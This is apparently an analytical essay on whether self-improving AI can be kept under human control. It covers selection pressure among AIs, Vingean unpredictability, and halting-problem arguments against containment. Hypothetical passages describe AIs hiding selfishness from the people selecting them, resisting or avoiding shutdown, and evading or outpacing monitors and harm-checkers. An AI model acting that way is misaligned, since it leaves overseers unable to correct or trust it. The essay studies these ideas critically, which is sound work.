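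The model assumes that preserving values costs a fixed share of growth forever, which may be wrong. If the cost is a fixed sum, such as for storing a description of the values and checking it now and then, it becomes negligible as the keepers get richer, and their growth rate approaches that of the expanders. Bostrom's argument is stronger for values that slow an agent's growth, like a preference for leisure, than for values an agent can hold while working as hard as its rivals.

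The keepers also never shrink in this example, but only lose share. That loss matters a great deal if the expanders can seize what the keepers already have, and less if they can't. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that even if people solved the technical problem of giving AIs the values they intend, good values might lose to "locust-like" ones that aim only at growth. One reader of his talk guessed that letting locust-like values spread unchecked would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%, but thought serious countermeasures would be necessary if defenders in space had no large advantage over attackers.

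### Hendrycks on selection among AIs

Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to AI. His two main claims are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

To support the claim about selection, he argues that AIs will meet Lewontin's conditions. There will probably be many AI agents with different goals and abilities, because companies and armies want different things. New agents will resemble old ones, because developers copy code and reuse data and architectures even when they train a system from scratch. Some agents will also spread more widely than others. Digital generations can be very short, so changes that take biological evolution thousands of years might take AIs much less time.

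Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. He imagines one company that tells its AI never to break the law and another that tells its AI only not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, an AI so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives an example closer to self-improvement. An AI that helps people develop smarter but less interpretable AIs behaves selfishly in this sense, because it reduces human control over what comes next.

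His historical evidence is that developers have repeatedly given up transparency for performance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and large language models picked up abilities their makers had not expected. These cases show that competition can erode properties that help people control AI, but not that the surviving systems are selfish, except in a sense so broad that it includes any program that takes somebody's job. Such a program may have no tendency to resist being switched off.

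If Hendrycks is right, an outsider could predict the general character of future AIs but not any particular design. He compares this to predicting eclipses before anyone understood gravity. This outcome prediction depends on competition continuing. He accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition and so thwart selection, which is close to Bostrom's conclusion.

### Landry and Ellen on self-maintaining machinery

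The systems theorist Forrest Landry makes a stronger claim. In his view, no one could keep a sufficiently self-reliant AI safe for humans in the long run, even if its makers gave it good goals. Remmelt Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, sets out the argument in ordinary language. It concerns "self-sufficient learning machinery", meaning a system that learns and that makes and maintains all its own parts without human help. The steps are roughly these:

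1. Physical parts wear out, so the machinery has to keep producing replacements. It is therefore a changing population of hardware and code.
2. Each part has many effects on its surroundings, and the machinery tracks only some of them.
3. Some of these effects happen to help parts of that kind to persist or multiply. Parts with such effects become more common, whatever goals the system has.
4. Machines need different conditions from living things. Making silicon chips takes temperatures above 1,400°C, while human bodies have to stay near room temperature.
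5. Over time the machinery therefore changes the environment to suit itself, and the result is lethal to humans.

Landry and Ellen call this process substrate-needs convergence, where a substrate is the material something is made of. The AI never has to decide to harm anyone, and inspecting its plans would not reveal the problem.

Ellen argues that an AI could not fully correct the drift, even if it noticed it. In this account, correction is a loop in which the system detects effects, models them, simulates what they will lead to, compares the result with its values and acts. Each step misses something, and the errors add up. Correction also removes the harmful variants the system can detect and leaves the ones it can't, so over time it selects for variants that escape detection.

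He also does not think that superior intelligence would let a mind control its own evolution. His example in *The convergent dynamic we missed* is *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. A cat eats the rat, and the parasite reproduces in the cat. The rat is far more intelligent than the parasite, but this does not protect it. Landry estimates that selection among machine parts would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years.

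The example shows that simple things can exploit complicated ones, but not that they must win, since rats still exist and most of them are not being steered towards cats. The main argument has the same gap. Steps 2 and 3 establish that some selection will escape control, but the conclusion requires this selection to be stronger than everything that opposes it. In terms of Price's equation, a nonzero covariance is not enough, because deliberate redesign can push the average back. Ellen writes that all control is incomplete and that what matters is whether the possible amount exceeds the necessary amount. Answering that would require comparing how fast harmful variants spread with how fast the system finds and removes them. He includes no formal reasoning in the post and no calculation for the figure of 500 years.

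*Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short summary of the theory, nevertheless holds that a safe system of this kind is impossible in principle. A critic in the comments on *The Control Problem* calls the scenario plausible but denies that it is logically inevitable. For example, machines could move elsewhere in the solar system, or engineers could design AIs with the restraint that evolution gave human children. The critic also mentions India's sacred cows, which humans have long declined to eat despite being more intelligent. Ellen replies that even if most machines left Earth, enough would stay to kill everyone. He agrees that engineers would try to build in restraint, but doubts that it would survive once the machinery was modifying itself. He adds that even if control were impossible only in practice, that would be enough reason to restrict AI development. This may well be good advice, but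 it is a much weaker claim than the theory makes.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs may meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selection under those conditions tends to produce selfishness. They argue that this holds for blind selection, and that AIs are more like domesticated animals. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and often kill a dog that bites people or stop it from breeding. Dog breeding involves variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, yet it has produced the opposite of what Hendrycks expects.

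Boudry and Friederich consider an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, an AI is domesticated as long as people decide which systems to develop, copy and release. It would "go feral" if it began to copy itself without supervision and compete for computing power and money. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that truly Darwinian competition of this kind would be very dangerous. They add that a domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AIs to be lethal, much as some breeders have selected dogs for aggression.

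Market competition does not necessarily make a technology less safe. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety and regulators required it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt the company. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from both technologies, because it has far more uses and its makers understand it less well. They reply that breeders were just as ignorant of genetics for thousands of years and still shaped their animals. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because they also note that crop breeders without this knowledge sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

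A breeder can select only against visible traits. Unlike a dog, an AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so selection cannot have made it selfish. For the deception to count as Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without designers ever noticing and responding effectively, and Boudry and Friederich have seen no compelling reason to expect this. But selecting against visible selfishness creates the conditions for hidden selfishness to spread, as Ellen argues about machine parts. Whether it would spread depends on how good the inspections are. Measurements of drift in present AI systems are more informative about this than analogies with dogs.

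They expect self-improving AIs to escape blind selection as well, because such AIs would plan their own evolution rather than leave it to such a clumsy process. This is persuasive for a single AI, but Bostrom's argument still applies to many competing AIs because it doesn't assume that selection is blind. Even if every keeper and expander in the two-lineage example designed its successor with perfect foresight, the shares would change exactly as before. The keepers could foresee this change, but they would need power over the expanders to stop it.

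### Exact copying

Another reply is that there won't be enough variation for natural selection. DNA copying makes about one error per 100,000 units before the cell repairs them, and Boudry and Friederich cite a final rate of at most one in ten billion. Even at that rate, errors accumulate over the many cell divisions between parent and child, which gives natural selection enough variation to act on. Computers can copy much more accurately. A program can compare a short numerical fingerprint of a file with that of its copy, and copy the file again if the two differ. With enough checks and spare copies, an AI could make accidental changes to its code so rare that they hardly matter.

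Checking each copy's fingerprint against the original's is a good answer to the worry that an AI's values will decay through copying mistakes. But a self-improving AI also changes itself on purpose, and a matching fingerprint confirms only that the copy is accurate. If a deliberate change had side effects nobody foresaw, accurate copies would preserve them. The AI might avoid this by freezing the part of itself that holds its values and improving the rest, and it may have its own reasons to protect its goals this way. Freezing works only if the two parts can be separated and the frozen part still means the same thing to a much more capable system.

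Exact copying doesn't refute Hendrycks, who needs only some resemblance between generations and can point to the developers who keep producing new variants. It only partly answers Ellen, who is concerned with newly learned code, newly made hardware, and their effects on the outside world.

### A single agent with no rivals

Selection between agents requires a population of them. If a single AI controlled everything and no rival could arise, there would be no such population, and the AI could devote as many resources as it liked to its values without being outcompeted. Bostrom's and Hendrycks's arguments both depend on competition between agents, so they would not apply in this case. Bostrom welcomes this, since a singleton is his remedy. Hendrycks thinks many AIs will develop side by side, so one is unlikely to leap ahead of all the others overnight.

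Ellen denies that the case is possible. He thinks the distinction between one agent and many does not hold for machinery that can swap its parts, copy its code and spread over large distances. Selection would then act on the components inside the supposed single agent. *The Future of Darwinism* makes a related point about organisms and suggests that neurons may compete to form connections.

Cancer is a clearer example. The cells of a body vary, pass on their mutations and divide at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions, and a tumour is a lineage of cells that multiplies at the body's expense. Most human bodies still suppress this competition among trillions of cells for decades, which is good evidence that a whole can control selection among its parts for a long time. But bodies acquired their defences because animals with poor defences tended to die before they had offspring.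 A singleton would have no such history of failed rivals, so it would have to get its internal defences right by design. If it got them wrong, no one outside would be strong enough to correct it.

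## Can a less intelligent observer predict a more intelligent agent?

An observer too weak to correct a self-improving intelligence may also have trouble predicting what it will do. Vernor Vinge ran into this problem as a novelist. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, quotes him recalling that he tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. An author can tell readers that a character is a genius, but can't give the character cleverer plans than the author can think of.

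### The argument from chess

According to Vinge's principle, you can't foresee every action of an agent that is smarter than you. The usual derivation uses the chess program Deep Blue. If you could name the move Deep Blue would make in every position, you could make those moves yourself and play exactly as well as it does. You don't play that well, so there must be positions in which you can't name its move. By building a program that played better than they did, the IBM engineers also gave up the ability to foresee all its moves.

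Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play and to observers who predict without help from a machine. In a comment on the article, a reader objects that anyone could in principle find Deep Blue's next move by working through its program with pencil and paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its calculation. The principle therefore concerns what an observer can predict with limited time and computing power.

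*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) trained neural networks on about 15 billion move ratings from Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines, to predict how it would rate each legal move in a position. The largest networks reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, without searching ahead through future moves. As the derivation suggests, a system that learns to predict a strong player can become a strong player itself.

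However, even the most accurate of these networks picked Stockfish's top move only 63.5% of the time, according to *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025). Some of its other picks were probably about as good, since a position often has several good moves. Still, a predictor that plays worse than Stockfish can correctly predict most of Stockfish's moves.

### Yampolskiy's proof

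Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the chess argument into a general proof. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person, and unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions that an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
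2. Then the person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, which is a contradiction.
5. Therefore no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.

Line 2 is reasonable if the prediction arrives early enough for the person to use it. Line 3 is weaker, because two people can give the same answers without being equally intelligent, as when a schoolchild copies from an answer book written by a mathematician. Similarly, an observer could learn the system's decisions by running an exact copy of it on another computer with the same inputs, without becoming any smarter.

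Yampolskiy could fairly reply that the observer and the computer together are as smart as the original. But the proof would then show only that people can't predict a superintelligence unaided, and overseers can use machines. However, a copy run for this purpose is itself a superintelligence that someone has to keep under control.

Even if every line of the proof is correct, it shows only that a person can't predict every decision, which means they get at least one wrong. That establishes very little about how often predictions fail. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an observer's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence, but this doesn't follow from the proof. He repeats the argument unchanged in *On Controllability of AI*.

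An overseer may not need to predict a decision if the system has to submit it for approval first. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people can work out in their heads which two primes multiply to give 8,633, but it is easy to check that 89 × 97 does. A weak chess player can follow a forced checkmate she would never have found herself.

This stops working when the observer lacks the knowledge to recognise a good answer. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. In the strong form, the agent uses facts we don't know, so we couldn't tell that its strategy would work even if we saw it. In his example, a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool her house could understand why running cold river water over the walls would help, but she couldn't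 tell from a sketch that an air conditioner would work.

She would be convinced if someone switched the air conditioner on. An overseer can often judge a plan by its results in the same way, but this doesn't help if trying the plan might do serious harm.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its exact moves, but they knew it would try to win and could expect it to beat almost anyone. Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for how we become less sure of an agent's exact actions, but more sure of the outcome, as the agent gets smarter. Being less sure of the moves but more sure of the result sounds contradictory, because the moves determine the result.

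Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, as White does at the start of every chess game, and an observer gives each a probability of 5%. Her probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that over many such positions, the moves she rates at 5% occur 5% of the time. Another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to her probabilities. On any given turn, she assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

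A simpler game of ten turns shows why she is right. On each turn the player goes left or right, and one direction loses immediately. Working out which direction is safe takes Deep Blue a second and would take the observer a year. She therefore assigns a 50% probability to each direction on every turn, for both players. RandomBlue survives all ten turns with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Deep Blue does the calculation every time and is almost certain to survive.

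The observer can't predict whether Deep Blue will go left or right, but she can predict that it will go in the safe direction, because she knows that the same calculation determines both which direction is safe and which one Deep Blue takes. RandomBlue's choice has no such connection to safety. This difference decides the game, but her 50% probabilities for left and right don't reflect it.

An observer with unlimited computing power would calculate Deep Blue's move herself and assign it a probability of 100%. RandomBlue, drawing its moves from that distribution, would then play identically to Deep Blue. Vingean uncertainty is therefore possible only for reasoners with limited computing power, which includes every real overseer.

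*Perceived System Predictability* (2026), a study of how well users think they can predict a system, distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing something knowable, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the system. The uncertainty about RandomBlue's moves is aleatory, so watching more of its games would not help an observer predict them. The uncertainty about Deep Blue's moves is epistemic, but watching more games might not help much either, because the observer could know every line of the program and still lack the time to run it.

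She also interprets a surprising move differently depending on which player makes it. Suppose she now knows some chess and gives better-looking moves higher probabilities. If RandomBlue makes a move she considered unlikely, she concludes that it has probably blundered and expects to beat it sooner. If Deep Blue makes the same move, she expects to do worse than before, because Deep Blue chose it over the move she thought best and has probably found something she missed.

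### What an outcome prediction needs

To predict the result of an agent's actions without predicting each action, an observer needs to know the agent's goal. If someone had secretly programmed Deep Blue to lose, a beginner would have found its moves no easier to foresee, and she would have wrongly predicted that it would win.

The observer also needs to know that the agent is competent enough for its task. Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, according to a reader's correction to Arbital's *Deep Blue*, and lost only in the rematch a year later. Deep Blue was already playing to win in 1996, and most people could not have predicted its moves, but anyone who confidently predicted that it would win the match would have been wrong.

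Finally, the agent has to be coherent, meaning that its actions on different occasions serve the same goal. If a taxi driver headed for the airport on one street and for a restaurant on the next, both his turns and his destination would be hard to predict. Experiments are needed to determine how coherent AI systems are.

Past behaviour may not reveal what a competent, coherent agent will do in new circumstances. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an agent that tries to maximise a known measure of success and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where people observe it. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. It has learned how well each works on ordinary patients, but then it has to treat patients who also take another drug that fixes their blood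 pressure. Two different models of the disease fit everything that anyone has observed, and the example's equations give these success rates:

| What the AI believes | Ordinary patients | Patients on the second drug |
|---|---|---|
| First model | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% |
| Second model | A 40%, B 60% | A 80%, B 40% |

The AI will give ordinary patients treatment B whichever model it has learned. With the second drug, it will choose B under the first model and A under the second. Its past behaviour doesn't show which model it has. If it has learned the wrong one, it will also fail at its goal, so competence in a familiar environment doesn't guarantee competence in a new one.

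Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if observers can rule out at least one decision in the new environment, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one. They prove exactly when this is possible for changes like the one in the example. Roughly, observers can rule out more if the new conditions were already common in the environment where they watched the agent. Weak predictability would be enough for an overseer who wanted to rule out one dangerous decision.

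Unlike Vinge's principle, this limit would also apply to a more intelligent observer with the same data. To do better, observers need to learn something about the agent's model of the world, either by inspecting it or by helping to design it.

### Bostrom's three routes and his reply to Vinge

The goal is probably the hardest of these requirements to establish for an agent that nobody has built yet. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about counting grains of sand, for example. But he thinks we could still predict its motives by three routes:

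- **Design.** If designers can give an agent a goal that it will stably pursue, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. Knowing who will build the agent, and what they want, might tell us something about its behaviour before it exists.
- **Inheritance.** If an AI begins as a detailed software copy of a human brain, it may keep that person's motives, and some of them might survive later increases in intelligence.
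- **Convergent instrumental reasons.** Some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, help with almost any final goal. We can therefore expect many agents to adopt them, even if we don't know what those agents ultimately want.

The design route assumes that designers have solved the hardest part of the problem. Developers train current AI systems rather than writing out their goals, so they know which behaviour they rewarded but not necessarily what the system learned to pursue. Inheritance is also uncertain. Bostrom warns that copying or enhancing a mind could corrupt its values. Language models learn from human writing, but this connects them to human motives much more loosely than copying a brain would.

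Predictions from convergent reasons get better as the agent gets smarter, because a smarter agent is more likely to see what would help it. We can also use convergent reasons to infer some of what an agent wanted from what it built. In Arbital's example, if we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could infer that its builders wanted to transmit electricity efficiently, even if we didn't know what the electricity was for. This is useful, but the purpose of the electricity might be what we most need to know.

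Bostrom had already defended prediction against Vinge in the 1990s. Vinge had written that superhuman intelligence would put "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which everything was unknowable. In his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 collection of responses, Bostrom calls this a very strong claim. It means we know little about the world after superintelligence and also can't find out more. If this were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the transition go well, because nobody could foresee the effects of their actions.

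Bostrom expects a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also suggests that the world would settle into whatever state best satisfied its creators' values. In this "track hypothesis", each plausible set of values is a track that events follow to its end. Even if we knew the track, the final state could be hard to work out. For example, we might know that a superintelligence would maximise pleasure without knowing which physical structures produce the most of it.

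The track hypothesis is only as reliable as the assumption that creators can pass on their values. In 1998, Bostrom treated unintended values as the result of a serious mistake, but in 2012 he made successful design an explicit condition. The later version seems more sensible, given how little is known about whether designers will succeed. His objection to Vinge still holds, because anyone who can estimate the chance of such a mistake already knows something about what happens past the point where Vinge says prediction fails.

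The economist Robin Hanson raises a different objection in the same collection. Vinge had compared people trying to understand later minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replies that goldfish don't understand us because they can't think abstractly, whereas people can and already know a good deal about minds in general. He sees little reason to think smarter minds would have concepts they couldn't explain to us. This is a good argument that we could understand such minds in general terms, but it doesn't show that we could predict their decisions. Their explanations would also help only if we had reason to trust them, which was the problem with Good's docile machine.

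### Exceptions to Vinge's principle

Vinge's principle fails in simple domains where the observer already knows the best play. A superintelligence can do no better than draw at tic-tac-toe against a person who knows the basic strategies, and that person can work out which moves it could make without losing. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only while the agent is confined to the game. If it could turn its circuits into a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, it would have options that no analysis of tic-tac-toe covers. A beginner can't predict an ordinary chess program's moves but can be confident that it won't knock over the board.

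Physical laws also allow some predictions about agents of any intelligence. Yampolskiy's example is that we know enough chemistry to say that even a very smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, the research group AI Impacts describes a limit on prediction itself. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty that began at the size of an atom is as large as the disks.

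No amount of intelligence would let an agent calculate the ball's path beyond that point from its starting position. We can therefore predict that a superintelligence will fail at any plan that depends on such a calculation. It might still do well at pinball by watching the ball and using the flippers, so limits on prediction do not always limit what an agent can achieve.

Some systems are unpredictable because they are strange rather than smarter than the observer. Yudkowsky points out that an AI could surprise people by searching among solutions they rarely consider, while being less competent than they are overall. He thinks this explains most anecdotes about algorithms that do unexpected things. Surprise alone is therefore poor evidence of superior intelligence. Under Vingean uncertainty, an observer can't foresee an agent's actions but can still expect it to succeed. When a system is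 unpredictable only because it is strange, she has no reason to expect success.

### When an agent's success is reassuring

Deep Blue's programmers didn't have to worry about moves they couldn't foresee, because they knew its goal was to win at chess and it could do nothing except play chess. As the program got better, they could be more confident that it would win, which was what they wanted. But if an overseer doesn't know an agent's goal, greater confidence that the agent will achieve it is a reason to worry, because she should expect the agent to prevail wherever its goal conflicts with hers.

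*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that Vingean uncertainty makes it hard to write concrete stories about how a misaligned AI (one that doesn't do what people want) could cause a catastrophe. A chess beginner can't describe how Deep Blue will beat her either, so the lack of a detailed story is only weak evidence that an AI is safe. But the beginner has good reason to expect to lose, because she knows Deep Blue plays to win and has seen how well it plays. Someone who predicts a catastrophe needs comparable evidence about the AI's goals and abilities.

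Knowing roughly what an agent's goal is may not be enough to predict whether it will act safely. Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state, and that most of them are unsafe. He concludes that unpredictability will always make a completely safe AI impossible. His proof doesn't establish this, because an agent can be safe even if we can't predict each of its actions. But he is right that knowing an agent will reach its goal doesn't help us predict harms that the goal doesn't rule out. A taxi passenger trusts her driver to stay off the pavement because she knows he cares about more than getting to the airport.

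Observers often have to infer an agent's goal from what it has done so far. Even if one simple description fits the results of all its past actions, other goals may fit equally well, and the agent's behavior may not reveal which one it has until it becomes more capable. For example, as long as people can switch an AI off, one that helps them because it values them may behave identically to one that helps them to avoid being switched off.

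## Do the theorems of computability rule out control?

An overseer who can't infer an AI's goal from its behaviour could study its program instead. The program and its inputs determine everything the AI does, so a good enough analysis might reveal in advance whether the AI will ever do harm. Theorems from the 1930s and 1950s limit what any analysis can achieve, and several authors have concluded from them that nobody could control a superintelligent AI.

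### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it would ever stop, because nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture that no such number exists.

The halting problem asks for a single method that can take any program and any input and always say correctly whether the program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such method. A short version of the proof runs as follows:

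1. Suppose that Halts(*P*, *x*) always gives the right answer, "stops" or "runs forever", for any program *P* with any input *x*.
2. The text of a program can itself serve as an input. So we can write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program *P* and works out Halts(*P*, *P*). If the answer is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops.
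3. Now run Contrary on its own text. If Halts predicts that it stops, it runs forever, and if Halts predicts that it runs forever, it stops. Halts is wrong either way, which contradicts line 1.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It can be laid out as a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text as input. Contrary does the opposite of each program at the point where that program's row meets its own column. It therefore differs from every row, although as a program it should have a row in the table. The lamp box and Lloyd's argument about deciders work in much the same way.

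In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. It covers whether a program ever outputs the letter X, for example, but not whether its code is shorter than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

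To see why the theorem holds, suppose a method could detect some such property, and suppose programs that never output anything lack it. (If they have it, the same argument works for the property's absence.) Let *G* be any program with the property. To find out whether program *T* stops on input *I*, we can write a new program that runs *T* on *I*, ignores the result, and then does what *G* does. If *T* stops, the new program behaves exactly like *G* and has the property. If *T* runs forever, the new program never outputs anything and lacks the property. The method would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

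### A perfect harm-checker

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI safety. They suppose that a procedure Harm(*R*, *D*) always decides correctly whether program *R* will harm people when the state of the world is *D*. A containment system would let *R* run only if the procedure's answer was no. They then write a program, HaltHarm, that takes a program *T* and an input *I*. It runs *T* on *I* in isolation from the outside world and, after *T* finishes, runs HarmHumans, a routine that harms people.

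*T* can't hurt anyone while it is isolated, so HaltHarm does harm if and only if *T* stops. Harm could therefore be used to determine whether *T* stops on input *I*, for every *T* and *I*. No procedure can do this, so Harm cannot exist. To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could simulate any program and that at least one of its operations harms humans. The Max Planck Society announced their result in a press release titled *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

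The proof is correct, but it relies on a definition under which a machine is containable only if the control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to run otherwise. Airport security does not work to this standard. A guard who finds a bomb in a suitcase keeps the suitcase off the plane without working out whether the timer is broken. A checker could likewise reject HaltHarm because it contains a harmful routine, whether or not *T* ever stops.

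Alfonseca's group accept that an approximate checker can have an error rate as small as you like, but never zero. These errors need not be dangerous, because if a checker rejects every system it cannot verify, its only errors are false alarms. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) describes a trilemma in which no general checker can at once approve only safe systems, approve all safe systems, and finish in a reasonable time. An overseer who fears a catastrophe should give up on approving all safe systems, which means rejecting some harmless ones, perhaps including the most useful.

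She may also not need to predict the harm. A monitor could watch HaltHarm run and stop it when it reached the harmful routine, even if no one knew beforehand whether it would get there. This is feedback control, as with the thermostat, and it works only if the monitor can detect the harmful step in time to prevent it.

### An order that nobody can obey

Yampolskiy says he wants to show that control is impossible in the strict sense, by mathematical proof from stated axioms. He quotes Yudkowsky, who distinguishes this use of "impossible" from the one that means "I can't see any way to do that".

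Yampolskiy's proof concerns explicit control, where a machine takes orders literally. Someone gives the machine the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done what it was told. Yampolskiy concludes that the machine violates the order in both cases and is uncontrolled. He compares the order to the sentence "This sentence is false" and distinguishes it from orders that merely can't be carried out, such as "draw a four-sided triangle".

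But no possible behaviour would count as obeying either order, so we learn nothing about the machine when it fails to obey. "Disobey!" doesn't specify any state for the machine to reach. Similarly, a soldier whose sergeant shouts "Disobey this order!" has not escaped the army's control. The machine could point out the contradiction and wait for a better order, and its owner would lose nothing.

Yampolskiy makes a different argument against delegated control. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy replies that after enough extrapolation these wishes would belong to different people, and the AI might have to replace us with them. This objection is serious, but it is an argument about values rather than a theorem. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

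A survey that he co-wrote is more cautious. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than 40 results and sort them by mechanism:

- **Deduction** covers limits on proof and computation, including the theorems of Turing and Rice and Wolpert's limits on prediction.
- **Indistinguishability** covers cases where different inner workings produce the same visible behaviour.
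- **Induction** covers the limits of learning general rules from finite experience.
- **Trade-offs** arise where several desirable conditions can't all hold at once, as in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting systems.
- **Intractability** covers problems that have answers but take too much time or memory to solve.

They list the containment theorem as proven, but mark the proof that AI is uncontrollable as not rigorous, with the comment "under degenerate conditions". That comment seems fair, since the proof relies on an order to disobey. They also question the definition of "superhuman" in the proof that superhuman AI is unpredictable.

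In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider uses five limits to argue that complete control of an AI is impossible. Complete control would mean that people can fully predict the AI's actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Three of the limits come from logic and computation: the order to disobey, the containment theorem, and Löb's theorem about systems that try to prove their own reliability. The other two are that moral judgement may not reduce to rules, and that an AI may have reasons to resist correction.

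These last two difficulties are real, but they don't follow from any theorem of computability. People disagree about whether a self-driving car should protect its passengers or a group of pedestrians, and they would still disagree if the halting problem were solvable. Haider recommends detecting and correcting deviations instead of pursuing complete control. Correcting deviations is itself a form of control, so the paper's conclusion is milder than its title suggests.

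### One method for every program

Yampolskiy argues that if controlling AI requires solving a sub-problem known to be unsolvable, controlling AI is impossible. The logic is valid, but the theorems show just that certain problems have no *general* solution. An overseer needs to solve them only for the systems she oversees.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, compares checking programs to proving theorems. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, no procedure can check every program, but a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to check. Engineers have also proved that an entire operating system works as specified.

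Alfonseca's group had anticipated this reply. They argue that verification works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would need powerful sensors and a Turing-complete programming language (one that can express any computation) to help with problems like epidemics and climate change. CSER answers that these problems are not arbitrary, so an AI could solve them without running arbitrary programs. A person with a pencil and enough paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they calculate.

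CSER's argument is the stronger one. Programmers write simple programs in Turing-complete languages every day, and the power of the language doesn't make those programs harder to check. But CSER acknowledges that a program someone could analyse in principle may still be too complicated to analyse in practice.

The search for "busy beavers" shows how hard particular cases can be. A busy beaver is a program of a given size, written for Turing's simple model of a computer, that prints as many symbols as possible before it stops. No general method can identify them. When Alfonseca and colleagues published their paper in 2021, mathematicians had found the busy beavers only for machines with up to four states, where a state is roughly a line of the program. The best known five-state machine stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and mathematicians had been unable to analyse about 40 others. In 2024 an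 online collaboration settled the remaining cases and proved that no five-state machine could beat that record. The six-state record in 2021 was already more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

People can sometimes settle cases that no general method covers, but the effort may grow enormously with the size of the program, and AI systems are vastly larger than five lines. However, busy beavers are extreme cases by definition, and engineers can choose to build systems that are easier to analyse.

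### Building systems that people can check

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes to do this deliberately. Engineers would start from parts with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, instead of training a system and then trying to certify it. They could build infinitely many systems this way, and every one would have the property.

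Stopping is a property of this kind. Each layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so the whole network finishes in a fixed time. A language model that produces text piece by piece could continue indefinitely, but developers stop it after a set number of steps. An agent calls the model repeatedly and may run forever unless the number of calls is also limited.

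Once a model is certain to stop, a second program can check each output before anyone receives it and replace a bad output with a harmless default. Everything the system releases will then pass the check, whatever the model does. Such a check is easy to write for some properties, such as whether a probability lies between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises every harmful plan, a problem that Melo and colleagues set aside.

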